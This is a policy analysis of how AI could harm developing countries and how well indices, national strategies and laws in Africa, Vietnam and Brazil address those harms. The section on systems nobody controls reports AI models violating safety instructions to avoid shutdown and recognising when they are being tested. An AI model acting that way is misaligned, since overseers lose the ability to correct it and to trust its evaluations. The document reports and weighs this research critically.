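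Countries that lose this advantage would also have worse terms of trade, meaning their exports would buy fewer imports. Workers who compete with software would have to accept lower prices, while their country would start paying foreign companies for AI. A handful of firms control the chips, the cloud services and the training of the leading models, and the UN panel notes that even businesses outside the AI industry pay more because of that market power.

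Suppose a country earns $6 billion a year from call centres and back-office work. Its foreign clients automate some of the work, cut their orders by 30%, and pay 20% less for what remains. Export income falls by 44%, to $3.36 billion. If import prices stay the same, an hour of call-centre work buys 20% less imported medicine. If the government collects 25 cents in tax on each dollar of these earnings, it loses $660 million a year just as thousands of people need unemployment support. It may well cancel plans to hire engineers to test AI systems. The figures are invented, but they show how economic decline could weaken a country's defences against every other harm on the list.

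The argument depends on how clients respond when the work gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes each call-centre worker 50% more productive and the price of a call falls by a third. If clients order the same number of calls, income and jobs both fall by a third. If they order 50% more, income and jobs stay the same, and if they order twice as many, both rise by a third. Extra orders no longer protect income and jobs once a system can handle the whole call alone, the kind of system Abungu and colleagues have in mind.

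Recent data do not settle whether AI will reduce employment in developing countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* cites a major online freelance platform that reported a 39% fall in jobs outsourced to developing countries in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. It also cites studies suggesting that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others that find no measurable effect. In India, generative AI reduced job postings for the white-collar occupations it can most easily take over, and entry-level workers were hit hardest. Yet employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.

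These findings can all be true at once. Someone who hires a freelancer for a week can switch to a chatbot the next day, while a bank with a call centre abroad has contracts to honour and staff to replace. Employers can also post fewer vacancies for years before total employment falls. None of these figures include outsourcing workers in India, the Philippines or Kenya. The findings are decent evidence that demand for some tasks is falling, but much weaker evidence that export income and tax revenue will fall too.

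Even a severe loss of outsourcing would directly affect only a small part of the workforce. According to the World Bank, generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones. Nearly 90% of workers in the poorer half of those low- and middle-income countries are in firms with fewer than ten people, mostly in farming, shops and hospitality. But knowledge-intensive services provide a growing share of middle-class jobs, and other industries depend on them. *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (Global Issues, 2025) reports a broader worry from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Poorer countries have many workers and little capital, so he sees them gaining most from technology that uses labour, which rich countries have little need to invent.

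### Deadlier wars

Leaders who start wars usually risk soldiers' lives, and may lose public support if too many die. Autonomous weapons reduce that risk, so Abungu and colleagues expect more leaders to start wars. AI could also let a small group mount an attack that once needed an army, and make the attackers harder to identify. Two automated systems might respond to each other's mistakes with strikes and counterstrikes before any commander can intervene.

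This matters most where fighting is already common. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020, and more than 50 involving only non-state groups in 2017. Some scholars doubt that armies and militias in poorer countries could obtain the most advanced weapons, because they lack the expertise and computing power. Abungu and colleagues reply that outsiders often supply these groups. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have all been accused of sending drones and other arms to factions fighting in Sudan. Fighters can also smuggle weapons or adapt commercial drones, and prices tend to fall.

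That is a good answer on access, but it doesn't establish how many more people would die because of AI. Some of the paper's examples are drones, which can kill without AI if a human pilots them. A government with better weapons might also end an insurgency sooner. The UN panel doesn't address this question because its mandate excludes military AI. It does address biological weapons, which Abungu and colleagues also fear. The panel says that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

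### Governments that never fall

A dictator needs many people to inform on neighbours, censor newspapers and fire on crowds, and some may refuse. Abungu and colleagues argue that AI could do much of this work cheaply and without moral objection. Software agents could watch dissidents around the clock, remove their writing and send them threats. Autonomous weapons could break up a protest that soldiers would have joined.

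Citizens in many poorer countries have little protection against AI-powered surveillance. Data protection laws are missing or poorly enforced, courts are often corrupt, and governments have co-opted many of the civil society groups that might object or starved them of funds. Researchers have already raised the alarm about AI-powered surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and Abungu and colleagues cite similar reports from Latin America, Asia and the Middle East.

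The evidence that such regimes would last is weaker. Rulers clearly want these tools, but nobody has shown that the tools keep them in office longer. Abungu and colleagues point out that only four Latin American countries were free of dictatorship in 1977, and they expect officials to repeat what their predecessors did. But many of those dictatorships later gave way to elected governments, so the same history also shows that repressive governments can fall. To keep such governments in power, AI would have to remove whatever brought the earlier ones down, such as soldiers who disobeyed orders.

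People could use advanced AI to harm a country only if it reliably followed their orders. AI that does not follow orders could also cause harm. Both dangers can be real, since different systems may behave differently, but research that makes AI more obedient reduces the second danger and may increase the first. A country that wants protection from both also needs courts and a parliament that can restrain the people giving the orders.

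### Persuasion and scams

An AI system that knows a person's worries and talks like a friend could steer them without their noticing. The developer may intend this, or the system may learn it while being rewarded for keeping people engaged. Abungu and colleagues think people in the Global South are especially vulnerable, because surveys found that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do, and because people in the Global South have less schooling on average. In sub-Saharan Africa, the adult literacy rate was 66% in 2020.

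It is doubtful that having less schooling makes people easier for chatbots to manipulate. The research behind this idea found that less educated people were more likely to believe false scientific claims, which does not establish that they are more vulnerable to chatbots. People who cannot read or have no internet connection also encounter fewer chatbots. According to the World Bank, 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with nearly 25% in high-income countries. Voice services that work on basic phones could quickly bring chatbots to more of these people.

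The UN panel has better evidence that AI itself can persuade people. Further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and careful instructions can add another 27%. In one laboratory experiment, a model designed to persuade shifted the views of opposition voters by as much as 25 percentage points. With some adjustment, small open models can be as persuasive as the largest ones, so a campaign would not need much money. Nobody knows how far these effects carry over to a real election, where people hear from many sources. Researchers found 82 deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, but this count does not measure how many votes the fakes changed.

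The panel also finds that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English. Their safeguards may also miss local forms of abuse, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have already had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

### Whose values and languages

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which over-represents some parts of the world. They then adjust the models using people's ratings of the answers or a written set of principles, and either can reflect the culture of whoever supplies it. Abungu and colleagues fear that if businesses and governments everywhere come to depend on such models, users will absorb Western values as though they were universal. They compare this to how American television spread American ideas about social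 relationships.

The paper's best example is a study of two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed far more secular values than its predecessor, GPT-3, and the study attributed the change to human ratings. But the study measured the models' answers, not their users' beliefs. The example also counts against the paper's claim that local adjustment would do little to change a model's basic outlook. If one round of ratings could make a model much more secular, ratings from Lagos or Jakarta could presumably shift its values in a different direction.

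Several groups have started to build alternatives. The World Bank lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and InkubaLM, which is trained on five African languages, and says that such models can sometimes outperform the largest global ones in local languages. Better performance in local languages solves only part of the problem, because a model can be fluent in a language and still reflect foreign values.

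Machine translation errors can endanger lives, whatever one thinks of arguments about cultural dominance. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The UN panel reports that machine translations into the language have rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and described patients' intravenous antibiotics to them as insecticides.

### Systems that nobody controls

The last route ends in mass death and possibly extinction. Abungu and colleagues write that developers cannot specify exactly what they want a system to do, and that the people who rate its answers sometimes reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. The system may therefore learn goals its makers never intended. A capable system might resist being switched off and gather resources to pursue those goals, and people could die because they were in its way.

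Local vulnerability would hardly matter in this case, since a catastrophe on that scale would spare nobody. The paper objects that this would be unjust, because people in poorer countries would die from a technology that others built and mostly profited from. Local vulnerability would matter a great deal in a smaller accident, such as one that knocked out banks or power grids for a few weeks, because a country with few engineers and no backup systems would take longer to recover.

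Abungu and colleagues' main evidence was that AI systems sometimes won games by exploiting glitches. The UN panel draws on newer, more worrying results. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable, and nobody has a dependable method of keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Disobeying an instruction in a laboratory is still very different from killing large numbers of people. As Thorstad objects, a system may benefit from power without seeking enough of it to overwhelm humanity. Abungu and colleagues speak of "a fair chance" of large-scale consequences if the problem persists, but do not give a numerical probability.

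### The gains, and the danger of adopting AI slowly

A government that kept AI out because of these dangers would give up a good deal. The World Bank argues that AI can supply expertise that poorer countries would otherwise need generations to train. In Ghana, students who had two half-hour sessions a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, gained nearly a year of learning in eight months, at about $5 per student. In Bangladesh, AI helped clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for an eye disease caused by diabetes.

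Results like these depend on power, connectivity, skills and good institutions, according to the World Bank's summary of its findings, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). Many places lack these. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses helped only those that were already doing well. The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence of faster growth or better public services at scale is hard to find.

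Its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s has AI raising the growth that developing economies can sustain from 4.1% to 4.9% a year, and that of advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%. Both groups grow faster, but the developing economies catch up more slowly. If these rates continued, the developing economies would double in size relative to the advanced ones in about 25 years without AI and about 56 years with it. A country can therefore grow richer because of AI and still lose bargaining power, which is part of what Abungu and colleagues fear.

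On current trends, productivity gains in advanced economies will be more than double those in developing ones, with slower adoption accounting for about two-thirds of the gap. Slow adoption often doesn't delay the harm, however. A bank in Ohio can automate its customer service whether or not anyone in Nairobi uses AI. A joint study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization covered 135 countries (Dawn, *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs*, 2026) and found a similar mismatch within the workforce, which a second Dawn report explains. Workers whose jobs AI could automate tend to be online already, so disruption can reach them soon, while those whom AI could make more productive often have to wait for the benefits because they lack a reliable connection.

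Computer security works in a similar way. In 2026 Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers can use the same skill to break in, and defenders can use it to repair flaws first. According to the UN panel, developers have limited access to the strongest such models to a select group of organisations. A hospital in Dakar outside that group must wait for others to fix its software, then install the repair before an attacker gets in, and it would be just as exposed if it avoided AI.

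Adopting AI quickly without checking it also causes problems. A medical tool in Nigeria, trained on data from high-income countries, recommended far too many laboratory tests. It is probably safest to adopt useful systems soon, in places where someone can test them and notice when they fail.

### What a country can block by itself

Abungu and colleagues doubt that domestic measures would achieve much. If people reach AI over the internet, they can get around a national ban with a virtual private network, and even China's firewall does not stop everyone. A government could try to restrict the data centres that run the models, but it may not know which ones to target, and they may be in another country. Abungu and colleagues therefore want poorer countries to influence AI while others are still developing it.

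The argument is convincing about bans, but institutions can also prevent harm without blocking access. For example, a court can strike down a president's surveillance budget, and the president cannot use a virtual private network to get around that ruling.

| Harm | What a country can do itself | What others control |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Retrain workers, find other sources of tax, help local firms use AI | Whether foreign clients automate |
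| Deadlier wars | Restrict its own army's purchases, police smuggling | Whether foreign states and companies supply weapons |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Give courts, parliament and the press power over surveillance | Whether vendors sell the tools |
| Manipulation | Warn voters, investigate scams, delay suspicious payments | How persuasive developers make their models, and which languages their safeguards cover |
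| Cultural subordination | Collect local-language data, adapt open-weight models | What goes into the original training |
| Misaligned systems | Keep hospitals, banks and power running during a failure | How developers train and test their models, and whether they release them |

Local institutions matter most against authoritarian rule, where the threat comes from the country's own government, and least against misaligned systems. A regulator in Accra could bar hospitals from using a dangerous model, but if the model can cause a catastrophe from a data centre in Texas, only its developer or the American authorities can stop it in time.

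Manipulation falls between the two. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for scams and cut off the people behind them. It can do almost none of this with an open-weight model, which criminals can retrain to remove the safeguards. The police, banks and mobile-money companies in the victims' country are then best placed to limit the damage.

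## What readiness scores and national strategies measure

A funder choosing between a programme for regulators in Ghana and one in Peru cannot visit every ministry to find out what its staff can do, and rankings and strategy documents are much easier to obtain. According to Stanford HAI, national AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. Several organisations also now score governments on their readiness for AI. Most of these scores combine computing power, skills, industry and law, and very little in them relates directly to whether a government could test a dangerous system or switch it off.

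### How the indices are built

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars. They aimed to measure how well each government can use AI to benefit the public, so they gave credit for computing power, a mature AI industry and digital public services as well as safeguards.

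| Pillar (weight) | India | Brazil | Kenya | Fiji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity (10%) | 96 | 88 | 69 | 16 |
| AI infrastructure (25%) | 63 | 66 | 39 | 38 |
| Governance (15%) | 64 | 78 | 71 | 27 |
| Public sector adoption (15%) | 79 | 95 | 62 | 66 |
| Development and diffusion (25%) | 55 | 47 | 35 | 31 |
| Resilience (10%) | 59 | 68 | 71 | 44 |
| Total | 67 | 70 | 53 | 37 |
| World rank | 27 | 22 | 68 | 108 |

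The calculated weights used here reproduce the published totals for India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Fiji to two decimal places. Under these weights, half of a country's total depends on its infrastructure and AI industry, which favours countries already strong in both. With equal weights, Kenya would score about 58 and lead sub-Saharan Africa, overtaking South Africa and Mauritius, which now rank just above it.

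Comparing ranks from one year to the next is risky. UCLA's *Data Critique* describes the 2024 edition as having 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars, and that edition covered only the use of AI in public services. In the next edition, China rose from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of what China can do, but they had also changed what the index measured, its indicators and their weights.

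The scores can also be wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the country had climbed to 49th. A month later, Oxford Insights replaced the whole edition because some of its figures were incorrect, and the Philippines moved up another six places to 43rd, almost as large a change as the seven-place gain first reported for the year. Its governance score, which Context.ph (2026) had given as 70.84, rose to 83.34.

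The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to measuring what a regulator would want to know. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* (2026), by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, describes how the center built the index's second edition. A local expert in each of 135 countries gathered evidence from November 2023 to September 2025 on AI policy and its implementation, the work of civil society, and enabling conditions. The evidence covers five subjects, including trust and safety, labour, and the government's own use of AI.

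The average score is about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North average 55, those in the Global South 27, and those in Africa 22. Where a policy exists, researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. In the Global South, 78% of the policies are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North.

Separating policies from their implementation is an improvement, but the Center accepts budgets, consultations and programmes as evidence of implementation. A ministry can hold a consultation without being able to enforce the resulting rule. The scores also depend partly on how much a single expert can find in each country.

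Two other measures are less useful for this purpose. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, first published in 2024, scores 174 economies from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and trade, and regulation. The regulation score mostly reflects how well the law suits digital business and the government's general effectiveness. For UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a team in each country completes a long questionnaire on law, society, science and education, the economy and technology. UNESCO then publishes a national report with recommendations, but does not rank countries. These reports are more useful to a government looking for its own gaps than to a funder comparing many governments.

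Countries can do well on one ranking and badly on another. Singapore is 7th on the Oxford index and Nigeria 70th, yet Nigeria scores slightly higher than Singapore on the Global Index (45.9 against 45.2). Kyrgyzstan is 119th on the Oxford index and second in Asia on the Global Index. The results differ because Oxford Insights scores countries on their means to use AI, while the Global Center scores them on their commitments to use it responsibly.

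### Where the 26.8% figure comes from

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers for the first edition of the Global Index found evidence of concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries they examined (26.8%).

They collected that evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so about half the period came before the release of ChatGPT. South Africa published a draft policy framework with a section on safety in 2024, too late to be included. The second edition groups its subjects differently, so a new count would not show clearly how much has changed.

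The standard was also low. A country qualified if researchers found a government policy, a government action or an initiative by anyone outside government, so a university project could qualify a country whose officials had done nothing. Researchers may also have missed government activity that left no public trace. The index left out 13 of Africa's 54 countries, so the share for the whole continent could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 13 had any activity, to 44%, if all of them did.

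Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three kinds. Its policy evidence was a passage in the Kenya Digital Masterplan calling for a future national AI plan to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. The passage recommended more research and assurance that systems work in a controlled and well-understood way before people use them widely. This aim is sensible, but a government can state it without having laboratories or inspectors. The 26.8% figure is therefore good evidence that AI safety had received little attention in Africa by 2023, but a funder can learn almost nothing from it about how many governments could have acted on AI safety.

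### Kenya's scores and the five tasks

Kenya scores 39.5 on the Global Index, third in Africa and above the world average, and about 52.6 on the Oxford index, third in sub-Saharan Africa. Neither score corresponds closely to the five tasks that make up institutional capacity.

| Task | What the scores partly cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee risks | Monitoring of new security risks, together with social, economic and environmental change | Whether anyone assesses a model before a ministry buys it |
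| Make and enforce rules | Policies, and signs that the government is applying them | Whether a regulator could make a foreign company comply |
| Test systems | The computing power and data that a test needs | Whether any public body has run a test and understood the result |
| Respond to incidents | Oversight bodies and monitoring systems | Who may suspend a system, and how quickly |
| Negotiate abroad | International cooperation | Whether Kenya has won a change in any contract or standard |

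Kenya's best result is for resilience, where Iida and colleagues rank it 18th in the world, ahead of Canada. Canada has an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced systems and advises the government on their risks. No African country had one when Segun and colleagues wrote. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of such institutes, which lets its officials learn from others. But the resilience pillar also covers how a government handles social, economic and environmental change, so a country could score well without having anyone who can examine a frontier model.

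The health ministry with the faulty tuberculosis tool could still have earned its country points for a strategy and a data protection law. A drill would reveal more than either index. Someone could tell the regulator that a hospital's AI system was failing, then record how long it took to confirm the fault, find the official with authority over the system and return patients to a safe alternative. Such a drill would be hard to run in 195 countries, which may be one reason that rankings rely on documents.

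A good rank doesn't rule out abuse either. Kenya and Ghana are among only six African countries that score above the world average, yet the Global Center cites documented uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk in both, as well as in Uganda. It also reports credible evidence of government misuse in 35 of the 135 countries it studied.

### What African governments write and say about risk

Even counting strategies is difficult. Iida and colleagues find 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa with a strategy in place or under development. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count only 13 in all of Africa that had introduced a strategy or draft policy by July 2025. The total depends largely on whether it includes countries that only plan to write a strategy.

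In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (July 2026), Iluobe and Selvan examined strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the Union issued from 2023 to 2026. They considered using software to sort the texts by topic, but the texts were too few and too varied for that to work. Instead, they read each one in full and rated it by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. They also rated how much detail each strategy gave on putting its aims into practice.

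AI safety concerns can be divided into two kinds. "Proximate" concerns are near-term harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. "Structural" concerns, which longtermists worry about most, are longer-term and harder for one country to address. They include the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals contrary to human welfare.

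The two are connected, because disinformation that damages an election today can weaken the parliament that would have to restrain a powerful president later. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that the distinction is not established, and cite a warning from Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone that such labels can confuse how soon a harm might come with how certain or severe it is. Iluobe and Selvan also borrow the idea of structural risk from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who used it for the ways AI changes incentives and the balance of power, as opposed to accidents and misuse. An AI system that pursues the wrong goal is closer to an accident. If a government took one of these dangers seriously and ignored the other, putting both in one category would hide the difference.

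All fourteen strategies rate High for emphasis on development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. The strategies' safety ratings vary much more.

| Safety rating | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | South Africa, Kenya, African Union |
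| Medium | South Africa | Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania | Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda |

When governments discuss safety, they mostly discuss near-term harms. Nigeria's strategy contains a formal risk assessment framework. Structural concerns are largely absent from the strategies and speeches, though Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than the others have.

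Four countries rate lower in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa rates higher. Ethiopia drops furthest, from Medium-high to Low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Specialists can put a careful chapter on risk into a strategy without changing what a leader wants to tell voters and investors. A funder who reads only the strategy may therefore overestimate political support for a safety programme.

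### How much weight the ratings can bear

The thirty-five statements come from eleven sources, or about three per source, so a single speech could change a country's rating. Iluobe and Selvan do not report having two people rate the same documents separately and compare the results, the usual way to check whether a rating depends on the reader. Their scale for detail hardly separates the fourteen strategies, since it classes all but Mauritania's as "Substantive".

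They acknowledge several other limits. Strategies tend to promise more than governments can soon deliver. The speeches come only from occasions where AI was the main subject, and speakers adapt to their audience. Some speeches and statements were also left out because of language. This last limit may matter more than it seems. Of the six countries whose strategies rate Low on safety, five use French or Arabic, and only Zambia governs mainly in English. This pattern may be a coincidence, and Morocco, which also uses French and Arabic, rates High. A second reader fluent in both languages could check the ratings.

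Half the strategies rate Medium-high or High on safety, which is slightly at odds with Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion that African governments pay comparatively little attention to it. The conclusion is stronger for structural concerns, but the published ratings combine structural and non-structural concerns in one score, so they don't show which governments mention structural ones.

Some governments may also be discussing structural concerns under other names. Kenya's strategy identifies "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems, and Iluobe and Selvan cite it as an example of attention to near-term harms. Yet both problems are arguably about dependence on foreign companies and the concentration of power, which Iluobe and Selvan's own definition treats as structural. The African Union's strategy uses the word differently. Okolo and Raji explain that it applies "structural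 risks" to unemployment, intellectual property, gender equality and unequal access to AI, and puts threats to democracy under risks to African values. It seems safe to conclude that these governments rarely discuss AI systems escaping human control, but it is less certain whether they neglect concentrated power.

Iluobe and Selvan say they measured how governments present AI in public, which is different from what governments can do. The Global Index gives some idea of the gap. Egypt and Benin have strategies that rate Low on safety, yet they are among the six African countries that score above the world average for responsible AI.

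The fourteen strategies come from the governments most engaged with AI, so they do not represent the continent either. Iluobe and Selvan expect the rest of Africa to pay even less attention to safety. That is plausible, though a government without a strategy may still have a competent data protection office.

### Asia and Latin America

Cai and Guan offer a broader but looser comparison. They classify governments by their strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships, together with measures of their capability. They describe most members of the African Union as putting development first, which agrees with Iluobe and Selvan. In their account, the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN try to balance outside rules through non-binding regional agreements, while India and Brazil seek more control over their own technology and regulation. Cai and Guan warn that without data on capability,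 a study of governance priorities can become a superficial comparison of policy texts.

However, a single label for a whole region hides many differences between countries. Morocco and Zambia share a label, although their public statements on risk are at opposite ends of Iluobe and Selvan's scale.

Latin America's leading countries score higher than Africa's on the Global Index. Brazil scores 63 and Chile 62, both in the world's top fifteen, while Nigeria leads Africa with 46. On the Oxford index, Chile is only 50th, and its governance score of 54 is lower than Benin's 61. Neither index measures how often Latin American or Asian governments discuss concentrated power or loss of control, so the absence of these concerns from African strategies may not be unique to Africa. Even New Zealand, which is far richer than any country in the African study, built its AI strategy around what Iida and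 colleagues call an ethos of "going for growth".

### Why the strategies leave so much out

The simplest explanation is scarcity, since a government that cannot supply all its clinics with electricity may sensibly leave uncertain or distant risks until later. The Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks widespread access to electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this, but reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening and that dependence on foreign technology is growing. A country that waits until it is richer may already be committed to foreign technology through its contracts, data centres and standards.

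A lack of money explains why a country has no laboratory better than it explains why its strategy omits a risk, because it costs almost nothing to write that a few companies may gain too much power. The ratings also do not follow national income very closely. Ethiopia and Rwanda are among the poorest of the thirteen countries and their strategies rate Medium-high, while Egypt is among the richest and its strategy rates Low. Thirteen cases are too few to settle whether scarcity explains the omissions, and a poor country may also lack people who know enough about advanced AI to write about its risks.

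Iluobe and Selvan's other explanation is that optimism and outside influence shape what officials regard as a problem. Once a government has presented AI as a way to catch up with richer countries, anyone who raises a risk can seem to be obstructing that goal. They cite research by Shaleen Khanal and colleagues showing that large technology companies influence which issues policymakers prioritize.

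Companies do have access to African governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, contributed to the AI summit that Rwanda hosted in April 2025, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. But Iluobe and Selvan do not trace the inclusion or omission of any passage in an African strategy to a company, and Kenya's strategy even lists the power of platforms as a problem. Researchers could test whether companies influenced a strategy by comparing its early drafts with the final version and with what companies submitted in between.

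Iluobe and Selvan also give a more practical reason, which fits their findings better than the other two. Near-term harms have identifiable victims, including politicians who appear in deepfakes, and existing regulators can often deal with such harms. An official who worries that AI will concentrate power has no obvious law to amend. This would explain why even governments that write about safety at length say so little about structural risks.

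The reason affects what a donor should fund. If money is the obstacle, a donor can pay for staff. If companies have too much influence, new staff may inherit the same agenda, so it would be better to fund independent researchers and civil society groups. If officials lack workable proposals, they need something specific enough to adopt, such as a standard contract clause that lets a ministry leave an AI supplier and take its data.

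## Making AI law and enforcing it against foreign companies

A national strategy binds nobody, so a ministry that wants a foreign AI company to change its product usually has to use the law. The law must give a public body authority over the company. That body has to learn what the company sells, inspect it, penalise violations and check that the product has changed. Most of this is harder when the company's staff, servers and bank accounts are all abroad.

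### From the text of a rule to a changed product

The tuberculosis tool discussed earlier began to miss cases after a developer updated its underlying model. To order a repair, a regulator first needs a law that applies to companies abroad, which is fairly easy to draft. Vietnam's AI law covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in the country, according to the government's translation (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Kenya's and Nigeria's data protection laws cover companies abroad that process the data of people in those countries. The regulator still needs a lawyer who can prove the company's connection to the country, for example with its clinic contracts or its receipts from local customers.

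The law also has to specify which company is responsible. Vietnam's law distinguishes between the developer, who builds or trains the system, the provider, who puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it at work. The seller of the tuberculosis tool is a provider, and the clinics are deployers. The frontier developer that supplies the model may have no contract with anyone in the country.

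In Vietnam, a provider classifies its own AI system as low, medium or high risk, and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting a medium- or high-risk system into use. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact in Vietnam, and also a commercial presence or authorised representative there if the system needs outside certification. Officials have to read these notifications and look for companies that didn't send one. Procurement records would reveal a tool that hospitals had bought, but a free chatbot leaves fewer records.

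Vietnamese inspectors can demand technical files, system logs and training data to find the cause of a violation or an incident. However, providers' general duty to account for a high-risk system does not cover source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. Inspectors also can't enter a data centre in Oregon, so they see only what the company sends them and what they can learn by testing the product from outside.

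Fines are a weaker threat than they look because courts generally refuse to collect penalties for a foreign government. Unless the company chooses to pay, the regulator can take only money or property within its own country. If the company has annual revenue of $3 million there and $20 billion worldwide, and repairing the tool would cost $500,000, a fine of 2% of local revenue would be $60,000, which is cheaper than the repair. A fine of 2% of worldwide revenue would be $400 million, and the company would leave the country rather than pay it. The regulator can credibly threaten a fine only up to roughly what the company would lose by leaving, which is a lot in Brazil and very little in Fiji.

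Paying a fine also does not repair the tool. Someone has to examine new patient records a few months later to confirm that it is finding the cases it used to miss.

### Four countries in late 2026

| Country | What applies | Advanced general-purpose models | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law since March 2026, with a decree and a list of high-risk systems | Classified only as part of a particular AI system | Ministry of Science and Technology |
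| Brazil | Data protection and consumer law; AI bill still in Congress | No specific duties yet | Data protection agency (ANPD) |
| India | Voluntary AI guidelines alongside existing laws | Within the guidelines, but with no binding duties | Existing ministries and regulators |
| Nigeria | Data protection and competition law; AI bills pending in mid-2025 | No specific duties, only general ones on data and consumers | Data protection and competition commissions |

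Vietnam has gone furthest in writing AI law. The decree implementing its AI law took effect on 1 May 2026 and applies to foreign entities, according to a tracker by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A list of 46 high-risk AI systems followed on 15 August, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026).

VietnamPlus' *Quy định chi tiết một số điều và biện pháp thi hành* explains that the decree's risk classes apply to AI systems, and to a model only when it is a component of a specific system. This leaves an important gap, because a hospital product built on a frontier model can count as high risk while the model itself has no risk class, even if it is very good at finding flaws in banking software. The decree is much better suited to regulating the tuberculosis tool than to addressing the catastrophes that worry longtermists.

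Products already in use when the law took effect also have a grace period, which lasts until September 2027 in health, education and finance, and until March 2027 in other sectors. The authorities can suspend a product before then if they find a risk of serious harm.

The law leaves the size of fines to the government. According to CafeF's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực trí tuệ nhân tạo*, the draft that went to the National Assembly in November 2025 allowed fines of up to 2 billion dong (about $76,000), or 2% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations. For repeat offenders, the 2% applied to worldwide revenue. The final law has none of these figures.

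Vietnamese fines can be low. A decree of November 2026, which enforces a related law on the digital technology industry, caps fines for organisations at 200 million dong, or about $7,600. Báo Mới's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) lists penalties for using digital products to do something illegal and for lying to obtain subsidies for AI systems and data centres. While the decree was in draft, officials in the port city of Hai Phong warned that the cap might not deter large technology groups, and Tay Ninh province proposed tying fines to revenue. According to VnEconomy's *Cần rà soát lại mức phạt tối đa 200 triệu đồng*, the drafters replied that the cap was the legal maximum for the field and that they had added other remedies, such as making violators hand over illegal profits. If penalties under the AI law are on the same scale, a large foreign company will care far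 more about an order to suspend its product than about the fine.

Brazil is in nearly the opposite position. The bill its Senate passed in December 2024 would impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, set fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation, and make the ANPD the coordinating regulator. The lower house has not voted on it. Bernardes (2026) reported in *Câmara deve votar regulamentação de IA ainda em junho, diz Hugo Motta* that the speaker had promised a vote in June 2026. On 5 November the responsible committee was still waiting for its lead deputy's opinion, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), which adds that the bill's reach over American developers is unsettled. Any change by the deputies would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, which would be the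 end of 2028 even if it were published on 1 January 2027.

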